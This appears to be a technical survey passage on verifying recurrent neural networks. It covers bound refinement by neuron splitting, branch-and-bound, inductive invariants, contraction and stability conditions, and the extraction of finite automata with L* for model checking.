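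The range of the second ReLU can be split at zero, which means at x = 1. If x is at least 1, both ReLUs are active and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. If x is at most 1, the second ReLU is inactive, and the upper line for the first, (x + 2)/3, never exceeds 1. This single split proves the exact limit. Splitting the first ReLU instead, with Lin and Hong's slopes, proves only an upper bound of 1.5. Each split creates two subproblems, so choosing the right neuron can tighten the bound without adding subproblems.

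A recurrent network with 128 hidden neurons that reads 32 elements applies its activation function 4,096 times, so there are many ranges to choose from, and splitting k of them can produce 2^k subproblems. Lin and Hong start with POPQORN's bounds and, when these fail, select neurons to split in three stages. They first list the neurons whose ranges cross zero. They then rank these by SHAP, which estimates how much each hidden value contributes to the correct class's score, and keep the top five. Finally, they split the five from the earliest time step to the latest, because an early split can tighten the ranges at all later steps. After each split, the verifier recomputes those ranges. It splits again only in the parts that still fail, up to 31 splits, the number in a full tree of depth five.

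A ReLU is best split at zero, because the linear bounds are then exact on each half. A tanh or sigmoid stays curved on both sides of any split, so for LSTMs, Lin and Hong choose the split point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines.

They tested the method on the first 50 examples of each dataset. For each example, they raised the radius from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the unrefined bounds failed, then checked whether refinement could certify that radius. If it could, they counted the example as recovered, even though the certified radius may have grown by only 0.001. The table shows the results for ReLU networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs that Lin and Hong reshaped into sequences. Each entry gives the number of recovered examples out of those on which the unrefined bounds failed.

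| Steps | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| 12 | 16 of 47 | 20 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| 24 | 16 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Longer sequences reduced recovery most in wide networks, where it fell from 25 to 4 between 8 steps and 32. Greater width reduced recovery only a little at 8 steps but a great deal at 32. This is because the budget is fixed at five neurons, which is about 4% of the 128 activations in the smallest network but only about 0.1% of the 4,096 in the largest. Results were similar for pen strokes, which had 30 to 45 steps. Recovery was at most six of 50 examples in networks with 128 units, and zero in tanh networks of that width at 35 or 40 steps.

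Small LSTMs that read digit images followed the same trend. Refinement recovered 38 of 49 examples for networks with two steps and eight units, but only 8 of 50 for networks with seven steps and 32 units. Each additional step adds several gate approximations, so one split removes a smaller share of the total error.

Refinement always took longer than the unrefined method, and tanh networks took longer than ReLU networks. Most of the extra time went into verifying the subproblems, not the SHAP ranking. Lin and Hong compare their method only with the unrefined method, so the experiments do not show whether SHAP picks better neurons than a simpler rule would.

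### Branch-and-bound for any activation function

Branch-and-bound turns splitting into a systematic search. The verifier keeps a pool of subproblems, repeatedly splits one and computes bounds for both halves. If the bounds prove the property on a half, the verifier discards that half. Otherwise it returns the half to the pool. The proof is complete when the pool is empty. Most branch-and-bound verifiers split only ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a version for sigmoids, tanh, products and other functions.

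A split in an LSTM can affect several operations. For example, the cell state enters both a tanh and a product with the next forget gate, so narrowing its range tightens the bounds on both. GenBaB chooses the splitting point by the area rule that Lin and Hong later used, summing the gaps of all the operations involved. It calculates the best points for many possible ranges once per network, which took 761 seconds for an LSTM, and looks them up during verification.

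GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. A full calculation for every neuron would take too long, so the verifier saves and reuses the linear functions that bound each neuron in terms of the inputs. This rule accounts for both how loose a neuron's bounds are and how strongly the neuron affects the result. SHAP measures only the effect, but splitting an influential neuron gains little if its bounds are already tight.

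GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier that also uses gradient methods to adjust the slopes of lines and planes. Shi and colleagues tested it on three LSTMs, with a limit of 300 seconds per example. The first was the hardest digit classifier from the Prover experiments. They trained the other two on CIFAR10 and kept only images on which basic linear bounds had failed and an attack had not found a violation. The numbers are certified examples out of 100:

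| LSTM | Prover | α,β-CROWN without splitting | α,β-CROWN with GenBaB | Not broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| Photographs, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| Photographs, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

On the digits, most of the improvement over Prover came before any splitting, so better lines and planes contributed more to it than branch-and-bound. The figures for photographs are low partly because the easy images were removed, but about 80% or more of the hard ones remained undecided even though the LSTMs read only four elements.

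Splitting helped small vision transformers much more than LSTMs. On four of these transformers, it raised the number of certified images from between 1 and 11 to between 49 and 72. The gain on LSTMs may be smaller partly because GenBaB saves time by keeping the ranges of all other neurons fixed after a split. In a recurrent network, an early split helps partly by tightening the ranges at later steps, which Lin and Hong recompute.

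### Recurrent networks in verification competitions

α,β-CROWN won the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which compares tools on shared problems within fixed time limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe seven ranked tools. Three of them support recurrent networks according to their developers: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, which came third, and NNV, which came fifth. PyRAT carries several forms of zonotope through the network. NNV, the toolbox based on star sets, first runs the network on sampled inputs to look for a violation, then tries progressively tighter approximations and, where possible, exact analysis.

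The ranking does not show how well these tools handle recurrence, because it depends on total scores over 25 sets of problems, none of which the tool descriptions identify as recurrent. The sets they name include aircraft collision avoidance, image classifiers and power grid control. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% would end with a negative score. This scoring encourages caution but does not guarantee soundness. Both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT gave wrong answers in Tsao and Talbot's rounding tests.

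The competition continued in Lisbon in July 2026, as Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*. A separate competition, which Sasaki (2026) describes as complementary, covers networks in a closed loop with the system they control. Its 2026 edition had 12 problems and focused on feed-forward controllers.

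## Invariants that cover many steps or all steps

Unrolling, set propagation and linear bounds all get harder as the sequence grows, because each step adds neurons or approximation errors. Induction over time examines a single step instead. It relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds at every later step.

### Checking one step

For inputs between −3 and 3, the accumulator's bound h_t ≤ 3t is an invariant. It holds at the start because h_0 = 0, and each step preserves it because adding an input of at most 3 to a state of at most 3(t − 1) gives at most 3t. The same proof covers any number of steps. But the bound grows with t, so it cannot show that the output always stays below a fixed number. No invariant could show that, because an input of 3 at every step eventually takes the accumulator past any number.

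A leaky version, h_t = ReLU(0.5h_{t−1} + x_t), loses half of its state at each step. If its state is at most 6, the next state is at most 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6, so a network that starts at 0 never exceeds 6. No limit below 6 would work, because constant inputs of 3 produce the states 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, approaching 6.

A condition can hold at every step without being an invariant. The rotating two-neuron network from the discussion of boxes starts within 0.1 of the point (10, 10) in each coordinate and always stays within 0.15 of it. But the box of half-width 0.15 is not an invariant, because a step takes its corner (10.15, 10.15) to (10, 10.18), which is outside the box. The proof needs a smaller set, such as the disc of radius 0.15 around (10, 10). This disc contains the starting square and lies inside the box, and each step shrinks it by a factor of about 0.85. Because the general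 problem is undecidable, no search can find a suitable set for every safe network, so practical tools look only for sets of a particular shape.

### The snapshot network

Jacoby and colleagues automated the search for ReLU networks in a tool called RnnVerify. It replaces the recurrent network with a "snapshot network", a feed-forward network that computes one step at an unspecified time. The stored hidden state m becomes an ordinary input, and so does the time t. The snapshot network is therefore only one neuron larger than the original, whatever the horizon. For the accumulator it computes ReLU(m + x), with

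−3 ≤ x ≤ 3, 1 ≤ t ≤ 5 and m ≤ 3(t − 1).

RnnVerify sends two queries to Marabou, a verifier for feed-forward networks. For the first, Marabou searches for values that satisfy these constraints but give ReLU(m + x) > 3t. There are none, so the step preserves the limit. For the second, it searches for values with ReLU(m + x) ≥ 16. There are again none, since m is at most 12, so the output stays below 16 for five steps. If the second query did have a solution, that solution could be spurious.

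The tool considers only limits of the form α(t − 1) on the stored state. For a single memory neuron, it finds the slope α by binary search. α is too small if the step does not preserve the limit, and too large if the step preserves it but the property remains unproved. On the accumulator, any α that is at least 3 and below 3.25 proves the limit of 16. A search between −100 and 100 tries 0, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125, and the last proves that the output is at most 15.5.

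When several layers have one memory neuron each, RnnVerify bounds the first layer and uses the result to bound the next. Neurons in the same layer are harder to bound because each can depend on the others' previous values. Suppose one neuron follows p_t = ReLU(p_{t−1} + q_{t−1} − x_t), with x_t ≥ −3, and the tool tries the limits p_{t−1} ≤ 8(t − 1) and q_{t−1} ≤ 0. The limit on p passes, since 8(t − 1) + 3 ≤ 8t. But if the limit on q has to be raised to 2(t − 1), the bound on p_t becomes 10(t − 1) + 3, which exceeds 8t from step 4 onwards, so the limit on p now fails.

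RnnVerify therefore chooses all the slopes in a layer together with a mixed-integer linear program. The program requires every limit to remain valid through each step up to the horizon T, and it minimises the total gap between upper and lower slopes. The solver either returns a valid set of limits or proves that no limits of this form exist. If the limits are too loose to prove the property, the tool requires slightly tighter ones and solves again. Each program covers every step but only one layer. Jacoby and colleagues found that these programs were never the bottleneck, and that Marabou's checks of candidate invariants took 85% of the running time.

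### Speaker recognition over 2 to 180 steps

On a small network with one hidden layer, RnnVerify settled a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, the unrolling tool, had not finished after 24 hours. On shorter sequences, the two tools agreed that every test input was robust. Because RNSVerify is exact, this agreement is evidence against the suspicion, raised by the later comparison with exact stars, that RnnVerify's verdicts are wrong. The wording of the query may explain part of the conflict, because Jacoby and colleagues asked only whether the speaker with the second-highest score could overtake the first. A change that made a third speaker win would not count as a violation.

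In the main experiment, on six larger networks, RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries (67%) and could not decide the other 931. (Tran and colleagues counted 2,191 proofs in their own run.) The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest 95 minutes. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs the tool proved robust at each horizon. The column headings give the sizes of each network's recurrent layers.

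| Horizon | One layer of 2 | Layers of 2 and 2 | One layer of 4 | Layers of 4 and 2 | Layers of 4 and 4 | One layer of 8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 150 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 130 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 25 | 2 | 121 |
| 7 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 103 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 90 |
| 20 | 25 | 25 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 87 |

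Jacoby and colleagues explain the decline by noting that the limits keep rising while the neurons' real values usually level off. In the leaky network, a limit of α(t − 1) on the stored state is zero at the first step. A single input can then raise the state to 3, so α must be at least 3. With α = 3, the limit at step 20 is 57, although the true value is always below 6.

Interdependent neurons make this worse because the slope itself can depend on the horizon. In the example with p and q, the slope for p must be at least 3 + 2(T − 1), which is 9 for four steps and 41 for twenty. This fits the table, where networks with two neurons per recurrent layer lost no proofs and the one with eight lost most of them by the third step.

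The networks had about 220 neurons each, but only two to eight of them carried memory. Repeating the same test vector at every step also suits a snapshot network, since one input range describes every step. The method can also handle ranges that change linearly with time, such as 4t ≤ x_t ≤ 5t. Real speech changes irregularly from frame to frame, so a single snapshot would need a range wide enough to cover every frame, which would make its bounds much looser.

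### Polytopes that contain their own image

When a network's state levels off, a suitable invariant is a fixed region rather than a rising limit. Zhang and colleagues searched for such regions in their seven-neuron networks that judge the direction of moving dots. The set of allowed inputs stays the same throughout each phase of the task, so if the update maps a polytope of hidden states into itself, a state that enters the polytope stays there for the rest of the phase, however long the phase lasts.

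The search starts from a polytope the network can reach and computes its image after one step. If the image lies inside the polytope, the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier builds a larger polytope that contains both and tries again. If an interval estimate suggests that the larger polytope could lead to a wrong answer, the verifier abandons this attempt, takes one exact step and restarts from the resulting polytopes.

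The search may never end if each enlargement is too small. On the leaky network, adding only the newly reached states gives [0, 3], [0, 4.5], [0, 5.25] and so on, none of which contains its own image. Jumping ahead to [0, 8] works because its image is [0, 7]. Widening, a standard operation in program analysis, makes such jumps and guarantees that the search ends, but Zhang and colleagues considered it too coarse. They instead push each face of the polytope outwards just far enough to include the new corners. This takes less computation than finding the smallest convex set around both polytopes, but it does not guarantee that the search ends.

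The invariant search settled 27 of the 30 input ranges, compared with 23 for polytopes without invariants and 19 for exact stars. Its advantage came from the eight difficult ranges with positive inputs, which took it an average of 19 minutes each.

Invariants were less useful for a second property, that one strong reading in the wrong direction cannot determine the network's choice when all the others point the right way. The invariant search solved 23 of 48 cases, averaging 13 minutes each, while exact stars solved 29, averaging 30 seconds each. The contrary reading disturbs the hidden state, and the verifier has to follow that disturbance through the later steps.

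### Agents that must stay safe for ever

In a closed loop, an invariant has to cover the environment as well as the agent. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gives a sound method for proving that a condition C always holds. The method first computes all the actions the agent could take after any history of observations from states that satisfy C. A mixed-integer solver then checks that each of those actions, taken in any state that satisfies C, always leads to a state that satisfies C.

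This check pairs every action with every state, including pairs that never occur. Suppose the position of an object changes by x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t, the agent always chooses a_t = −x_t/2, and C is the interval [−1, 1]. The object's distance from zero then halves at each step, so it stays in C. But the possible actions range from −0.5 to 0.5, so the check also combines x = 1 with a = 0.5 and obtains 1.5, which is outside C. The method would succeed if the environment had more damping, as in x_{t+1} = 0.4x_t + a_t, where no combination exceeds 0.9 in absolute value. Hosseini and Lomuscio report no experiments with this algorithm.

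Hosseini and colleagues later kept the environment and the hidden state together and searched for invariants from two directions. The upward search starts with the initial states and adds the states reachable after each step, until a step adds nothing new. The downward search starts with every state the variables' ranges allow and applies the update until all remaining states satisfy the condition. It checks the first few steps of the real runs separately. On the leaky network, the upward search never ends. The downward search from [0, 100] reaches [0, 53], then [0, 29.5], and after seven steps about [0, 6.73], which proves a limit of 7.

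They tested the method on Cart Pole, a simulation in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Each run starts with the cart in the centre and the pole upright, and the property is that the pole never tilts beyond a chosen angle and the cart never moves more than one unit from the centre. For an agent with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, the proofs took 5 to 12 seconds. The tool found within three seconds that an agent with one layer of 16 violated every limit. The agent with one layer of 32 was much harder to check, and two of its four checks timed out at 10,000 seconds. All the results are for a piecewise-linear approximation of the simulation. This matters more than usual for a proof that covers an unlimited number of steps, because a small modelling error can keep building up.

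The same team also wants to refute claims that something eventually happens, for example that a pendulum eventually swings upright. A run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal can repeat forever, which refutes the claim. But their published algorithm checks only whether the set of states at one step overlaps the set at an earlier step. If the states start in [0, 2] and grow by 1 at each step, the first two sets, [0, 2] and [1, 3], overlap even though every run eventually passes 10. A refutation therefore needs a further check that a single run returns to one of its own earlier states.

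Hosseini and Lomuscio's encoding, which defines each hidden state only once, is faster than the original unrolling method even at a fixed horizon. Hosseini and colleagues compared the two on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft and has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. Verifying five steps took more than two hours with unrolling and about 80 seconds with the newer encoding. Ten steps took 23 to 37 minutes with the newer encoding, and adding bound propagation cut this to 7 to 9 minutes.

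### Contraction

Besides having a bounded state, the leaky network gradually forgets where it started. If two copies begin in different states and read the same inputs, the difference between them at least halves at every step. A network F is contracting if there is a number λ below 1 such that

‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖

for all states h and h′ and every input x. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call such networks stable. A plain network with ReLU or tanh is contracting if ‖W_h‖ < 1, where ‖W_h‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Neither activation function ever moves two numbers further apart, so only the matrix could increase the difference.

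Contraction gives bounds that hold for sequences of any length. Suppose the network starts at zero, has no bias, and its input term W_x x_t always has norm at most B. Then ‖h_t‖ ≤ λ‖h_{t−1}‖ + B at each step, so the state's norm never exceeds B/(1 − λ). For the leaky network this is 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, the same limit as before. Similarly, if each input changes by at most r, the state changes by at most r‖W_x‖/(1 − λ). Input changes of 0.1 can move the leaky network's state by at most 0.2, however long the sequence, whereas in the accumulator they add up without limit. Thapliyal's certificate for linear state-space models has the same form.

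The check needs only one calculation on the matrix W_h, so its cost does not depend on the horizon. But a network can fail it and still be contracting under another measure of distance. The rotating network shrinks ordinary distances by a factor of 0.85, yet it can increase the largest coordinate difference by a factor of 1.2. Sometimes changing the scale of one neuron is enough. Consider

W_h = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]].

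This matrix can more than double the length of a vector. If we multiply the second neuron's value by ten, the same update has the matrix [[0.5, 0.2], [0, 0.5]], which shrinks the largest coordinate difference to at most 0.7 of its previous value. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) lists several sufficient conditions, including one that gives each neuron its own scale, and notes that some are easier to train with or leave the network more capacity than others. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper conditions as linear matrix inequalities, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

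### What a contracting network cannot remember

The price of contraction is long-term memory. Miller and Hardt prove that ignoring everything before the last k inputs changes the state by at most ε if

k ≥ log(B / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ).

For the leaky network and ε = 0.01, ten inputs are enough. A verifier could unroll ten steps, add a margin of 0.01 to the state, and get a result that holds for sequences of every length. With λ = 0.99 and the same B, it would have to unroll 1,026 steps. But a network with this kind of fading memory cannot reliably track whether an XML tag opened thousands of letters ago is still open, because the tag's effect on the state eventually shrinks below any fixed margin.

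To measure how much a contraction constraint hurts performance in practice, Miller and Hardt trained networks with and without one. For the constrained networks, they reduced the recurrent weights after every training update until a sufficient condition for contraction held. Higher scores are better for slot filling (labelling the words of a travel request), and lower scores are better for the other tasks.

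| Task | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, contracting | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting music | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot filling | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Plain networks performed almost as well as before, but LSTMs became clearly worse at predicting language, perhaps partly because the LSTM condition is very strict. If the forget gate can reach 0.9, the absolute values of the recurrent weights in each row must add up to less than 0.1 for the input and output gates, at most 0.025 for the candidate value and less than 0.01 for the forget gate.

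Miller and Hardt also found that their unconstrained LSTM language models behaved like contracting ones over blocks of about 80 to 100 steps on real text. They estimated this by searching for the pair of hidden states that moved furthest apart. Such a search can miss the worst pair, and its result does not cover inputs unlike the data, so it does not prove that the models contract.

### Gated networks and controllers

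A gated network's state can be bounded even when the network is not contracting. A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so a state that starts in that range never leaves it. For an LSTM whose forget gate never exceeds f < 1, the cell state satisfies |c_t| ≤ f|c_{t−1}| + 1 and therefore stays within 1/(1 − f), or 10 if f = 0.9. These bounds can be computed without search, but they are often too wide to prove anything useful about the output.

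Mamba's state has a similar invariant. Humphries and Midgley study an exact form of its update, h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + (1 − A_t)c_t, in which each number in the state becomes a weighted average of its previous value and a value c_t that depends on the input. The weight A_t lies between 0 and 1. If |c_t| never exceeds M and each number in the state starts between −M and M, they all stay in that range. Humphries and Midgley checked the proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

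No single λ works for such a cell, because A_t can come arbitrarily close to 1. But when it does, the new input has almost no weight, so the step adds almost no error. Suppose a change in the input moves c_t by at most η and changes the cell's step size, which determines A_t, by a factor of at most e^ρ. Then two runs from the same start stay within η + 2M(e^ρ − 1) of each other at every step. For M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.01, that is about 0.02. Their very loose bounds for whole blocks came mostly from allowing every possible input. For small changes around the actual inputs in their tests, a local bound was at most 12.7 times the largest change that attacks found.

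Even when a network's state stays bounded, its starting state can affect it indefinitely. According to *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026), two copies of a standard GRU that start in different states can read the same inputs and never converge. The paper proposes a "Contracting GRU" whose update guarantees convergence. The theory covers a continuous-time version of the network, so the guarantee applies to the discrete version only if its step size is small enough. In a trained version with 128 hidden values, the contraction condition held at all 26,888 time steps of the validation data, and the contraction rate varied little.

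Control engineers often ask for input-to-state stability, which means the effect of the starting state fades and the size of the inputs then limits the size of the state. The incremental version also requires runs from different starting states to converge when they receive the same inputs. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) proves input-to-state stability for LSTMs by first confining the state to an invariant set. It then computes a matrix of bounds for that set and requires the matrix's largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, to be below 1. The tighter set makes this condition easier to meet than an earlier condition by Terzi and colleagues. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) gives a condition for each layer and proves that a stack of layers is stable if every layer meets it.

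These conditions still exclude many networks that behave well. For GRUs, *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes this to worst-case bounds on the weights and on how strongly the functions can respond to their inputs. It analyses a control loop in which a gated network acts as a virtual sensor, estimating a quantity that no physical sensor measures.

*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) models a machine with a plain recurrent network, then designs a controller that makes the model contracting and an observer that estimates its hidden state. The two can be designed separately, and the combined loop still converges exponentially. This guarantee applies only to the model of the machine. Convergence also does not imply safety. The leaky network is contracting for inputs in [−3, 3], but its output exceeds 5 after three inputs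 of 3.

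## Replacing the network with a finite automaton

An invariant can cover sequences of every length, but it may be hard to find. For networks that read symbols, another approach is to build a finite automaton that imitates the network and verify the automaton instead. Because an automaton has finitely many states, a program can check its runs of every length in finite time. This is called model checking, and engineers use it on hardware and communication protocols.

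A deterministic finite automaton has a start state, a set of final states, and a table that gives exactly one next state for every state and letter. Let the letter a stand for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. The rule that every a has a b somewhere after it needs an automaton A with only two states:

| State | Next state after a | Next state after b |
|---|---|---|
| clear (start, final) | open | clear |
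| open | open | clear |

A accepts the empty string and every string that ends in b.

Suppose another automaton, H, accepts only the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on. It has three states: 0 (start and final), 1 (a b must come next) and 2 (an error, which it never leaves). To check whether L(H) ⊆ L(A), a program runs both automata side by side and lists the pairs of states they can reach together, which here are (0, clear), (1, open), (2, clear) and (2, open). The inclusion would fail only if the list contained (0, open), where H accepts and A rejects. It doesn't, so the inclusion holds for strings of every length. The search takes time proportional to the number of pairs and transitions. Bollig gives a linear bound for the same kind of search on Büchi automata, which read infinite strings.

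### Learning an automaton from queries

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that constructs an automaton for an unknown language from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether one string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton, the hypothesis, accepts exactly the language. If it does not, the answer includes a counterexample, a string on which the two differ. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, works through a run in which the unknown language is that of H:

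1. L* queries the empty string, which is in the language, and a and b, which are not. The empty string and a must therefore lead to different states. L* also queries aa (not in the language) and ab (in it).
2. So far b looks just like a, so L* gives them the same state. The first hypothesis has two states. Either letter leads out of the final state, and b leads back to it.
3. The equivalence query returns the counterexample bb, which the hypothesis wrongly accepts.
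4. L* adds bb and its first letter to its table. Adding a b to the string a gives ab, which is in the language, but adding a b to the string b gives bb, which is not. The strings a and b therefore need separate states.
5. The new hypothesis is H itself, and the second equivalence query confirms it.

The run needs membership queries for 14 different strings. If the language is regular and every answer is correct, L* ends with the smallest automaton for the language. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

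Running a recurrent network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder. If the hypothesis automaton rejects every string, the query is whether the network does too, and Bollig's undecidability proof rules out an algorithm that answers this for every ReLU network. Rounding turns the network into a finite automaton, but usually one far too large to compare with a hypothesis state by state. Extraction methods therefore replace the equivalence query with an approximate test.

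### Testing against a partition of the hidden states

Researchers extracted automata from recurrent networks before anyone used L* to do this. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Giles and colleagues proposed state clustering in 1991. This method runs the network on many strings, groups similar hidden states, and treats each group as one state of an automaton. In 1996, Casey proved that a network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to match the language's automaton.

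The difficulty is choosing how finely to group the hidden states. Omlin and Giles cut the range of each coordinate into equal intervals, which worked for networks with eight hidden values. With 50 hidden values, even two intervals per coordinate give 2^50 cells, or about 10^15. K-means clustering avoids this exponential growth, but the user must choose the number of groups beforehand.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, start with a single cell and split cells only when the network's classifications make it necessary. Their program explores the network's hidden states and the L* hypothesis in parallel. Any string the two classify differently is a counterexample, and L* receives no others. A conflict can also arise when the hidden states after two strings, a and b, fall into one cell but the hypothesis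 puts them in separate states. If the ending b distinguishes those two states, the program runs the network on ab and bb. If the network and the hypothesis classify either string differently, L* gets that string as a counterexample. If they classify both strings the same way, the cell is too coarse and the program splits it.

The search ends when the partition and the hypothesis agree. As Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, the network may still disagree with both, because the program derives each cell's transitions from a single hidden state. Suppose a is encoded as 3 and b as 0 in the leaky network h_t = ReLU(0.5h_{t−1} + x_t), which accepts if its state is at least 5.9. Let one cell hold the states below 3 and another the rest. The first state the program finds in the upper cell is 3, so it marks the whole cell as rejecting. The partition now agrees with a hypothesis that rejects everything,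 but the network accepts a string of six a's, which brings its state to about 5.906. To make such premature agreement less likely, Weiss and colleagues start the program with one accepted and one rejected string and make the first split much finer than later ones.

The first test used the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small two-letter languages such as "no three 0s in a row". The method recovered all seven correct automata from GRUs with two layers of 100 units, taking under two seconds each. The second test used 54 GRUs and LSTMs trained on random languages whose automata had five or ten states, with a limit of 30 seconds per extraction. In 36 cases the method finished with exactly the target language. The networks fell into 18 groups of three similar ones, and in 16 groups the extracted automata agreed with the networks on an average of more than 99% of random strings of length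 1,000. One extraction was clearly wrong, as the method accepted a two-state automaton for a five-state language. The grid of Omlin and Giles did much worse on networks of this kind, often producing more than 60,000 states and still not finishing after 1,000 seconds.

### Random tests and a cap on size

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) requires only black-box access to the network. It replaces the equivalence query with a random test that compares the network and the hypothesis automaton on strings drawn from a chosen distribution. If they agree on every string in a large enough sample, then with confidence 1 − δ they disagree on less than a fraction ε of strings from that distribution.

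If the network's language is not regular, the test may keep finding disagreements and L* may never stop. Their algorithm, Bounded-L*, therefore ends the search when the automaton has too many states or a membership query becomes too long. The last automaton has then failed its test, but a weaker guarantee remains. If the test found k disagreements among r strings, Mayr shows that the original ε can be replaced by

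(ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. With three disagreements among 199 strings and 95% confidence, this is about 8.7%, compared with 5% if the automaton had passed.

Mayr applied Bounded-L* to five LSTMs and repeated the extraction many times, varying ε and δ for the first LSTM and setting both to 0.05 for the other four:

| Language used for training | LSTM's error on it | Different automata extracted | Number of states |
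|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that are empty or end in a | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| A three-letter language | 43% | 6 | 11–13 |
| The same language, other training data | 33% | 11 | 4–27 |
| A protocol for resending lost messages | 25% | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Valid sessions in an online shop | 0.006% | 6 | 3–13 |

An automaton can imitate a poorly trained network well, since extraction aims to reproduce what the network learned, not what it should have learned. For example, all six automata extracted from the LSTM with 43% error disagreed with it on less than 5% of test strings. For the LSTM with 33% error, disagreement was always above 5%. Extraction from the same network also produced different automata from run to run, partly because each run drew different random strings, so anyone using an automaton to explain a network should extract several.

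### Brackets without a depth limit

As with nested XML tags, no finite automaton can track brackets to every depth. One that handles nesting up to depth d needs d + 2 states, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to d and one for errors. H is the automaton for d = 1. If a network also accepts aabb, that string is a counterexample to H, and aaabbb is a counterexample to the next automaton. As long as the network keeps counting correctly, L* never finishes.

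Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z, using about 44,700 strings with nesting up to 11 levels. They ran each extraction for 400 seconds. With their partition, the automata followed the language to depth 8 for both networks and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With random tests, the automata reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM, with 87% and 94% agreement. Random strings rarely contain nested brackets. For example, the chance that four random characters from this 28-letter alphabet form (()) is 1 in 614,656. The partition method has a larger advantage here than on the small regular languages because almost all random strings are unbalanced, and even a crude automaton correctly rejects them.

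The GRU had not learned the rule perfectly. Near the end of the extraction, the partition method found a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted. The method also found faults in an LSTM trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses, even though the LSTM had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the LSTM accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no counterexample of its own in 400 seconds.

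Such faults also make extraction harder, because L* has to reproduce every irregularity it finds. One GRU was trained on simple lists in JSON, a common data format. A handful of states would describe the intended language, but the extracted automaton had 441 when time ran out. It matched the network on all the training strings and every random string tested. In the extended version of their paper (2024), Weiss and colleagues interpret large automata for simple languages as a sign that the network has failed to generalise as intended.

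### Extracting first and checking afterwards

The simplest way to verify a network with an automaton is to extract the automaton from the network, check whether its language is included in the property, and report the result as the result for the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out two ways this can go wrong.

First, the property may hold for the automaton but not for the network. In Mayr's online shop example, the LSTM misclassified only one of 16,000 test sessions, but it accepted a session in which a customer fills the cart, empties it and then buys. Most of the extracted automata reject this session. A model checker checking for purchases from an empty cart could therefore pass such an automaton even though the network accepts one. This can happen even when the automaton and the network rarely disagree, because the violating strings may all be among those on which they differ.

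Second, a counterexample may be spurious. The first hypothesis in the L* run accepts bb, which violates the rule that no accepted string may begin with a closing bracket, but a network that accepts only ab, abab and so on satisfies the rule. Running the network on bb shows that it rejects the string, and L* can then use bb to improve the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues build on this idea by checking the property against each hypothesis while L* is still learning.

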